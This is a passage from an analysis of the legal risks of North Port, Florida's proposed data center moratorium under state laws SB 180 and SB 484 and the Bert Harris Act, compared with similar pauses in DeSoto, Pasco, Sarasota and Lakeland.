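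A recent ruling somewhat helps the company. In August, Circuit Judge Sandra Upchurch sided with home builders who had sued Palm Coast, a city on the Atlantic coast, over its impact fees. Builders pay these fees toward roads and other services, and the city had more than doubled some of them. Upchurch found that the higher fees were a land development regulation more burdensome than the previous one, according to Palm Coast Observer's *Judge rules Palm Coast impact fee increases violate state law* (2026). 93.1 Coast Country's *Judge Rules Against Palm Coast's 2025 Impact Fee Increases* (2026) reported that the city disagreed with the ruling and was considering an appeal.

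A trial judge's decision doesn't bind a court in Sarasota County, and the Palm Coast case didn't involve a moratorium. But a judge who counts a fee as a development regulation could easily count a freeze on approvals as one too. The city still has the better argument on the text, but it can't be confident of winning, and an early injunction could end the pause in practice long before a final judgment.

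### The rules the city wants to write

SB 180 threatens the permanent rules more than the pause. A new limit on generator noise or cooling water would clearly be "more restrictive." A requirement that the commission vote on data centers would be too, because it would add a step to the approval process. According to the complaint filed by 1000 Friends of Florida, a developer has already sued Orange County with a similar argument. The county had required a majority of commissioners plus one to approve some plan changes in its rural area.

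Even modest rules could cause a dispute, because the law doesn't define "more restrictive or burdensome." In their complaint, the plaintiffs ask whether the phrase covers a rule that only requires more information, or a package that loosens some standards and tightens others. For example, North Port might want every data center applicant to submit a sound study and name its cooling system, which would add work but not stop anyone from building.

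The Florida Department of Commerce, which reviews changes to comprehensive plans, has read the phrase broadly. In July 2025 it declared an Orange County plan amendment void, citing conflicts that included policies on tree canopy, stormwater and contaminated land. The department doesn't routinely review ordinary changes to a city's development code, so North Port might avoid state review by putting its data center standards in the code rather than the plan, but a resident could still sue.

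Eighteen months looks like a sensible length because a moratorium that began on September 22 would end almost six months after section 28's bar lifts. The city could draft rules during the first year and adopt them after the bar lifts. A one-year pause would have ended nine days too early for that. The commissioners discussed the length mainly as time for research, so the timing may be a coincidence.

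The plan would still have two weaknesses. A plaintiff could argue that holding hearings on a draft before October 2027 amounts to proposing it. A hurricane in the summer or fall of 2027 could also trigger section 18, which would block new restrictions until after the moratorium ended.

SB 180 has an exception for applications that a private owner makes for its own land. The city can enforce the resulting plan changes, permits and approvals even when they are more restrictive. If North Port Holdings 300 agreed to limits on noise and water in its own application, the exception should allow the city to enforce those limits. The company has some reason to negotiate, because Deep Park's apartments appear to need the commission's approval.

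### Attempts to change SB 180

Twenty-five cities and counties sued the state over SB 180 in September 2025, according to WUWF's *25 cities and counties, including Manatee, are suing the state* (2025). Their lawyers argued in Weiss Serota Helfman Cole & Bierman's *SB 180 Complaint For Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law mixes unrelated subjects, imposes costs without paying for them and intrudes on home rule, the power of local governments to run their own affairs. 1000 Friends of Florida sued in October and added that the law is arbitrary and too vague.

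In December 2025, Circuit Judge Angela Dempsey refused to block the law but let the challenge proceed, according to WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025). The following March, she dismissed most of the main complaint but allowed a few claims to continue, according to Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026). Hoodline uses AI to help produce its articles, so its account should be read with some caution. The city of Ocoee had lost a separate challenge before an administrative judge after the state declared the city's plan amendment void, Jim Saunders reported for the News Service of Florida.

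The Legislature came closer to changing the law in 2026, when the Florida Senate unanimously passed SB 840, but the House never gave the bill a hearing. Busch says it would have ended the statewide limits in July and confined future ones to rebuilding after hurricanes. If it had become law, SB 180 would have posed little risk to North Port by the August hearing.

Other laws from that session may also matter. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) wrote in July that they restrict how local governments regulate rebuilding after disasters and limit the use of subjective standards to deny applications. That limit could make it riskier for the city to reject the campus on vague grounds, such as the character of the area. SB 180's wording could also change before October 2027. Garcia (2026), in *A rewrite of Florida's growth management laws could be coming in 2027*, reported in December that a broad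 revision was possible in the next session.

### What SB 484 gives the city

SB 484 took effect on July 1, 2026, less than three weeks before North Port received the application. The provision that matters most to the moratorium, quoted in the law firm Carlton Fields' summary *Florida Senate Bill 484*, states that local governments "shall maintain the authority" over planning and land development regulation "granted by law with respect to large load customers."

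A large load customer has an expected monthly peak of at least 50 megawatts (MW) at one location. The peak is the highest average over any 15 minutes, so a brief surge could qualify a campus that usually uses less. The City of Lakeland's *Proposed Ordinance No. 26-018* (2026) defines the term to count tenants together if they share a site under a colocation or similar agreement, so a developer couldn't avoid the law by leasing seven buildings to seven smaller customers under such an agreement.

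The public estimate for the North Port campus is 50 MW. That is just enough to qualify under SB 484 if it is the campus's peak demand, and if it is the average, the peak must be at least as high. But the company could still design for a peak of 49 MW. SB 484 would then not preserve the city's authority over the campus, and SB 180 would apply as it does to any other building, so a smaller data center might be harder for the city to regulate than a larger one.

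The law also bars water managers from giving a large-scale data center a permit for water use that would harm the area's water resources or that local zoning and planning rules prohibit. The centers must also use reclaimed water where getting it to the site is feasible, according to *Preparing Putnam County for Large-Scale Data Center Development* by Florence (2026), a candidate for the Putnam County commission. These rules may have little effect in North Port. The company plans to connect to public water lines, so it may not need its own permit, and the city's zoning doesn't currently prohibit data centers. SB 484's protection for electricity customers doesn't depend on the city's actions, because state regulators set the rates.

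The final law probably does not restrict nondisclosure agreements. Carlton Fields goes through its provisions and mentions no such restriction. It describes a narrower change to public records, under which a data center company can no longer get a second year of confidentiality after the first 12 months. In July, Florence asked Putnam County to prohibit secret agreements with data center companies, which would have been less necessary if the state had already done so. North Port would therefore probably need its own rule if commissioners want to know about these agreements.

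### Whether SB 484 overrides SB 180

The city can argue that SB 484 is newer and more specific than SB 180. Courts often prefer a specific law to a general one when the two conflict, and the Legislature knew about SB 180 when it passed SB 484 by wide margins. If cities couldn't write stricter rules for large data centers until October 2027, SB 484's promise of local authority would mean little for more than a year. Lakeland's moratorium cites SB 484 in its findings and includes no hurricane exemption.

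The argument against it depends on the words "maintain" and "granted by law." A city can maintain only the authority it has, and SB 180 had suspended some of it a year earlier. SB 484 doesn't mention SB 180 or moratoriums, and judges are reluctant to conclude that one law implicitly repealed part of another. The failure of SB 840 also suggests the House wanted to leave SB 180 in place.

People who follow the issue disagree about what the laws allow. Florence believes SB 484 supports a temporary moratorium but not an outright ban. WUSF's *Pinellas commissioner seeks to block data centers despite state law* describes SB 180 as leaving Pinellas County no way to stop data centers. Busch calls the two laws contradictory. None of these views comes from a court. More than a dozen counties have adopted moratoriums, which shows that local officials are willing to take the legal risk but not that they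 would win in court.

North Port's defenses also conflict with each other. To escape SB 180's wider bar, the city would argue that a moratorium is not a land development regulation. To rely on SB 484, which preserves authority over land development regulation, it would argue that a moratorium is one. Lawyers can make both arguments as alternatives, and the city needs only one to succeed. The company has the reverse problem, because it would argue that a moratorium is a land development regulation under SB 180 but not under SB 484.

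SB 484 probably gives the city enough support to defend a temporary pause on a campus of at least 50 MW. It gives weaker support for permanent rules before October 2027 and none for applying the moratorium to smaller data centers.

### When a delay costs the city money

To win under the Bert Harris Act, an owner must show that a government action "inordinately burdened" an existing use of its land or a vested right. A vested right is a right to build that the government can no longer take away by changing the rules. An existing use can include a future one that is reasonably foreseeable, suits the land and isn't speculative. The restriction must also defeat the owner's reasonable expectations for its investment or make the owner carry an unfair share of a burden that the public should bear.

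The act usually excludes temporary restrictions, but a restriction on development that lasts more than a year can qualify, depending on the circumstances. The 18-month length of North Port's pause therefore hurts the city under this act, although it helps under SB 180.

The remedy is compensation for the property's lost market value. Before suing, the owner must give the city notice and an appraisal. The city must then make a settlement offer, which can include permission to build. A successful claim wouldn't void the moratorium, but the commissioners might prefer to approve the campus rather than pay for the delay.

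Suppose, for illustration, that the site would be worth $10 million with approval and investors expected a return of 10 percent a year. A buyer who had to wait 18 months for approval would pay about $8.7 million, so the delay would cost the owner about $1.3 million. The company's actual loss could be close to zero if its plans remained incomplete for most of the pause, since staff couldn't have approved them anyway.

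The company can point to zoning that allows heavy industry and to a plan that has reserved the area for employment since 2002. The city can answer that a campus with no announced tenant or cooling system is still speculative and that the owner remains free to build warehouses. The city's answer seems stronger for now, but it would weaken if the company signed a tenant and secured a supply of electricity.

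The U.S. Constitution is less of a threat to the pause. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that 32 months of moratoriums on development around Lake Tahoe were not automatically a taking of property that required compensation. Judges must weigh the facts of each case, including the economic loss and what the owner could reasonably have expected. North Port's pause is shorter and leaves the owner other ways to use the land. But the justices suggested that moratoriums longer than a year may deserve special skepticism.

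### Applications filed before a rule changes

In Florida, filing an application doesn't by itself give a developer the right to be reviewed under the old rules. A city can usually apply a new restriction if officials were working on it before the developer applied. Lawyers call this "zoning in progress," and the best-known Florida case is *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980).

In North Port, the company filed its application the evening before the commissioners voted to schedule the moratorium. If officials had not begun work on data center restrictions before then, the company can argue that no restrictions were pending when it applied. The city can reply that the first application was incomplete and that the revised version arrived almost six weeks after the vote. A court might have to decide which filing date counts.

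A developer can also gain a vested right by spending heavily, in good faith, in reliance on a government act such as issuing a building permit. North Port Holdings 300 has no approval of any kind, and buying land because of its zoning usually isn't enough. Its claim is therefore weak, though it could improve if staff reviewed the plans and told the company that they met every requirement.

Lakeland tried to prevent such claims by stating in its ordinance that filing, review or a finding of completeness creates no vested right. A city can't settle whether a right has vested just by declaring it, and Lakeland acknowledges this by leaving any valid vested rights intact.

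### Which option is riskier

The compromise lets staff review the campus but not approve it. It could still conflict with SB 180, as could the complete stop that Petrow wanted, because both delay approval and rely on the same uncertain hurricane clause.

The complete stop would be harder to defend. Refusing to process a site plan burdens "review" as well as approval, so it gives a plaintiff a second reason to invoke SB 180's wider bar. It would also take away the company's chance to correct its plans, which Doleatto reported was the basis of Fuino's warning. The longer delay would increase any compensation under the Bert Harris Act. If the full review took six months, the company would wait about two years under Petrow's version, compared with 18 months if staff reviewed the plans during the pause.

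Petrow's version does have one legal advantage, since the company couldn't use the pause to build a better case. Under the compromise, the city could reduce that risk by telling the company in writing at each stage that review does not guarantee approval and that new rules may apply. State deadlines could still force a decision before the pause ended.

The compromise is still the safer choice because the company keeps its place in the process and would find it harder to show serious harm, at least until its plans are complete. The greatest risk under either version is an SB 180 lawsuit with an early injunction, which would let staff approve the campus under the old code if the company's plans were ready.

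## How other Florida governments treated projects already under way

DeSoto County, Sarasota County, Pasco County and the city of Lakeland paused data centers in July and August 2026. DeSoto exempted the applications it already had, Pasco and Lakeland stopped reviewing theirs, and Sarasota County had none. Unlike these pauses, North Port's ordinance would let staff review a project while withholding approval.

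| | Length | Size threshold | Vote | Projects already under way | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Port | 18 months | None reported | 4-1 (first vote) | Review continues, approval withheld | Application still incomplete in mid-November |
| DeSoto County | 1 year | None reported | 4-0, one recusal | Exempt | County rejected a rezoning in October, with another vote ahead |
| Sarasota County | 1 year | None reported | 5-0 | None pending | Pause runs until at least July 2027 |
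| Lakeland | Up to 1 year | None for data centers, 50 MW for other businesses | 4-3 | Review stopped | Project Swan's future unclear |
| Pasco County | 1 year | 2.5 MW | Unanimous | Frozen | A 19.9 MW project cannot proceed |

North Port's 18 months is long for Florida. Palm Beach County's *ULDC Revisions Staff Report* (2026) lists ten counties that had adopted moratoriums by August, and seven of them chose one year. Bay County chose six months, Leon County chose 18, and Miami-Dade's pause lasts until the county adopts rules for data centers.

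Lawyers' advice probably explains some of this. Cotey reports in *Pasco unanimously adopts moratorium on data centers* that Pasco's attorney, Jeffrey Steinsnyder, said a moratorium could legally last only a year, although commissioners could extend it later. Leon County evidently disagreed. Steinsnyder may have been thinking of the Bert Harris Act, which makes compensation more likely once a restriction lasts longer than a year.

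The four shorter pauses will all expire before SB 180's bar on stricter local rules ends in October 2027. Those governments will have to extend their pauses, adopt permanent rules while the bar is in force, or start accepting applications under their old codes.

Officials were less divided than the split votes suggest, since nobody on the five commissions voted to reject a pause on data centers altogether. Demetrius Petrow voted no in North Port because he wanted a stricter pause, and Lakeland's three dissenters said they wanted a narrower one.

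### DeSoto County exempted a project, then rejected it

DeSoto County's leaders badly wanted DCIP Group's proposed data centers because they hoped for millions of dollars in tax revenue. In March they rezoned 34 acres for the company at a decommissioned power plant. DCIP Group then applied to rezone more than 800 additional acres, and the county tried to speed up the project through a special economic program.

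*DeSoto County fast-tracked data center project, now commissioners may hit pause* (Herman, 2026) describes how accelerated reviews and the county's interpretations of its own rules helped DCIP Group's project move forward. In May, planning director Misty Servia emailed a consultant on the application that "we don't have time to go through the normal review and comment process," Suncoast Searchlight reported. The county's growth plan prohibits rezoning farmland to create power plants. DCIP Group planned to run its data centers on natural gas instead of the electric grid, but officials accepted the company's position that the rule didn't apply.

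Residents opposed the project at meeting after meeting. On June 23, after nearly three hours of public comment, the commissioners told their attorney to draft a one-year moratorium on new applications. The attorney said the moratorium wouldn't cover pending applications, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *After public outcry, DeSoto County moves forward on data center moratorium* (2026).

The county's planning commission, an advisory board, disagreed and in early July recommended a two-year moratorium that included DCIP Group's applications. The county commissioners followed their attorney's advice instead and adopted the one-year version on July 28, with four in favor and the fifth recusing himself, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto approves data center moratorium, but controversial project can advance* (2026). Commissioner Elton Langford said the county could extend the pause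 later if it wasn't ready.

To many residents, the exemption must have looked like a way to approve the project while appearing to oppose it. Three months later, the county rejected the company's rezoning request after a hearing on October 27 (Herman, 2026, *DeSoto County rejects data center rezoning, with another vote ahead*). Another vote was still to come, and its outcome is unclear. DCIP Group had filed more than one rezoning application, so the second vote may have concerned different land.

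If the rejection stands, opponents will have won sooner because of the exemption than they would have with a freeze. If the commissioners had taken the planning commission's advice, the applications could have been on hold until the summer of 2028, and a more sympathetic commission might then have approved them.

A final rejection would also seem to end DCIP Group's exemption. The moratorium exempted applications that were pending in July, but another request to rezone the same land would be a new application, which the county has agreed not to accept until about the end of July 2027.

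### What the DeSoto vote left open

DCIP Group still has the 34 acres at the old power plant, where it said it would build its first data center. The October vote didn't undo the March rezoning. But if the company still needs to file a site plan, the county might treat that as a new data center application and refuse it until the moratorium ends.

Palm Beach County has a larger version of this problem. Its commissioners voted 5-1 in July to deny Project Tango, a proposed data center development in the western part of the county. But an earlier approval for more than two million square feet of data center and warehouse space on the site still stands, according to *Palm Beach County commissioners reject Project Tango* (Hoffman, 2026). The commission can't easily take back that approval.

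DCIP Group could also challenge the rejection. Florida courts treat the rezoning of a particular property as a quasi-judicial decision, so commissioners must base their votes on evidence from the hearing, somewhat as judges do. A circuit court can check whether they gave the applicant a fair hearing, applied the right law and had enough solid evidence, which requires more than residents' opposition.

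This is probably one reason the attorney wanted to leave the pending applications alone. If commissioners had voted to freeze one company's request, they might have had trouble convincing a court that they later judged it with an open mind.

The county has some good arguments if the dispute goes to court. One is the growth plan's rule on power plants, though the company would point out that officials had accepted its reading of the rule. Another is the uncertainty about water. DCIP Group's chief executive, Jon Brown, had said the project might use no water or as much as 3 million gallons a day, a range that would make the project's effects hard for the county to judge.

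### Why North Port couldn't safely copy DeSoto

DeSoto County could exempt DCIP Group from its moratorium without losing control of the project, because the company needed the county to change the zoning. North Port Holdings 300 doesn't need a zoning change, so if North Port had granted a similar exemption, city staff could have approved the company's campus without a commission vote.

The DeSoto result is therefore poor evidence that a full exemption would have been harmless in North Port. It better supports requiring a public vote on large data centers, since a vote let DeSoto's commissioners change course after months of supporting the project.

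Citrus County commissioners had imposed a moratorium on future data centers, but an existing proposal was still headed for public hearings. In June, officials announced that the applicant had withdrawn it and that the hearings were canceled (Espy, 2026, *Citrus County data center proposal withdrawn after resident backlash, hearings canceled*). Residents had strongly opposed the project, and the applicant may have expected to lose.

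Opponents in DeSoto, Citrus and Palm Beach counties all benefited from a process that put the project before elected officials. Three cases are too few to establish how often this happens, and projects that commissions approve quietly get less attention. But they show that a pending project can fail without a moratorium if someone has the authority to reject it.

### Pasco County froze a smaller project

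Pasco County, north of Tampa, took the opposite approach. Its commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium on July 14 (Arradondo, 2026, *Florida data center freeze*). It stops building permits, rezonings and site plans in unincorporated parts of the county, and it applies retroactively from May 27, the day the county first advertised the hearing.

A county has to announce a moratorium before voting on it, and a developer who sees the notice can rush to file. Pasco removed that advantage by backdating its moratorium to the notice. Courts may be more willing to accept this than a date chosen later, because anyone who filed after May 27 could have known that a pause was coming.

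The same method would not have covered North Port's campus, because the company filed its application the evening before the commissioners voted to schedule their moratorium. The campus would probably have been exempt if North Port had not expressly included pending applications.

Pasco's commissioners also lowered the limit for exempting small data centers from 10 megawatts (MW) in an earlier version to 2.5 MW. The developer of a proposed 19.9 MW data center near Interstate 75 had asked at two earlier meetings for an exception for smaller facilities like his, but he didn't get one. "The proposal over at Double Branch is inside this moratorium and cannot proceed," said David Engel, the county's planning director.

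Either limit would have covered the Double Branch project, but a 50 MW threshold like the ones in Holmes, Leon and Walton counties would not have. Under Pasco's low limit, a developer also can't avoid the pause by designing a campus for 49 MW.

Pasco can't rely on SB 484 to defend its freeze on the 19.9 MW Double Branch project, because the law preserves local authority only over customers of at least 50 MW. Commission Chairman Jack Mariano called the moratorium "rock solid," but the Double Branch developer would have a stronger case against it under SB 180 than the developer of a much larger campus would.

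### Lakeland and Project Swan

Lakeland's moratorium grew out of opposition to Project Swan, a 600,000-square-foot data center proposed for the west of the city. That is about two-thirds the size of the North Port campus. On August 3 the city stopped accepting or reviewing applications, so it can't review Project Swan during the moratorium. The developer's plans since then are unclear.

LkldNow (2026) reported that the city's pause covers data centers of any size and that the 50 MW threshold applies only to other businesses that use a great deal of electricity. The three dissenting commissioners objected to including all data centers regardless of size. Stephanie Madden thought some small ones might be suitable, especially in existing warehouses, where they could bring fewer trucks than a distribution center.

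Lakeland defines data centers by their purpose. Its pause applies only when running a data center is the main business, so a hospital can add computers to store its own medical records. Existing data centers can stay open but can't expand. North Port could use a similar definition to address Barbara Langdon's fear of shutting out useful projects.

Neither Lakeland's code nor North Port's lists data centers. Lakeland's city attorney, Palmer Davis, said staff already considered them prohibited for that reason, and he called the moratorium a "belt-and-suspenders approach." North Port's code instead tells staff to find the most similar listed use, which gives a developer a way to seek approval. Losing a moratorium in court would therefore do less damage in Lakeland than in North Port.

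Lakeland also owns its electric utility. Its moratorium covers projects outside the city that would use Lakeland's utilities, and almost 70 percent of the electric utility's territory is outside the city limits. The utility's largest customer on a single meter, a complex run by the supermarket chain Publix, uses about 18 MW, so one 50 MW campus would need nearly three times as much. North Port's commissioners don't have this control over power because Florida Power & Light serves the area.

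### Sarasota County had nothing to freeze

Sarasota County's commissioners had the easiest decision because nobody had applied to build a data center in the areas they regulate, though one company had asked about land along Cattleman Road. They voted 5-0 on July 8 to halt the "acceptance, review and approval" of major data centers until at least July 2027, according to *Sarasota County blocks hyperscale data centers for at least one year* (Casale and Herman, 2026).

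The commissioners could speak freely because there was no applicant to sue over a lost opportunity. Joe Neunder, who was running for reelection, said his answer was "no, not now, never." Vice Chair Mark Smith asked staff to find out what code changes would keep data center companies from applying at all.

Even there, the existing rules weren't entirely clear. Planning official Michele Norton said staff didn't believe the code permitted large data centers, but it did allow a "data processing center" as an office use, Business Observer reported. A company could try to present its campus as one. By acting before anyone had tried, the county gained time to close that loophole without having to decide how to treat a pending project.

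### Another place to draw the line

Palm Beach County's staff proposed a compromise based on how far an application had progressed. Under their draft, an application that staff had found sufficient before the moratorium began could continue under the old rules, although the county could attach conditions to protect public health and safety. All other applications would stop. The county scheduled its final vote for September 24.

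This rule would have frozen North Port's campus, which still hadn't passed its sufficiency review in mid-November, and come close to the complete stop Petrow wanted. But if the company had filed a complete application in July, the rule could have let staff approve the campus during the moratorium. North Port's version is stricter than this rule for developers with finished plans but more lenient for those whose plans are incomplete.

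Palm Beach's staff were also more careful about the state laws. They copied SB 484's definition of a large user and exempted property "damaged" by the 2024 hurricanes, while North Port's ordinance used the vaguer phrase "impacted by."

### Lawsuits over the moratoriums

News coverage doesn't appear to mention a lawsuit against any Florida data center moratorium, though a local case could easily have been missed. The lack of a known case is only mild reassurance for North Port, because most of the moratoriums are less than six months old and a developer may prefer to wait one out or build elsewhere.

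Developers in other states have sued. A rural county in North Texas rescinded its moratorium about two weeks after approving it because a developer had demanded $100 million in damages, according to FlaglerLive's *Texas County Rescinds Its Data Center Moratorium After $100 Million Lawsuit* (2026). The county was in a weaker position than a Florida city would be, because Texas gives its counties much less power over land use than Florida gives its cities. Still, the developer got what it wanted without waiting for a final judgment, and a $100 million claim would frighten most local governments.

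Other companies have sued in federal court. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes claims that local governments wrote moratoriums to target particular developers and violated their constitutional right to due process. North Port would be somewhat vulnerable to that claim because its commissioners discussed one company's project at length while debating the pause. The city could respond that the ordinance applies to every data center and treats the pending application more leniently than new ones.

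A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's lawsuit over a data center moratorium partly because the developer had been inconsistent about which kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge dismissed the suit without prejudice, so the developer can refile. North Port Holdings 300 might have similar trouble in federal court because it owns land but has no approval to build a data center on it. A state lawsuit under SB 180 would be simpler because the plaintiff wouldn't have to prove a right to build.
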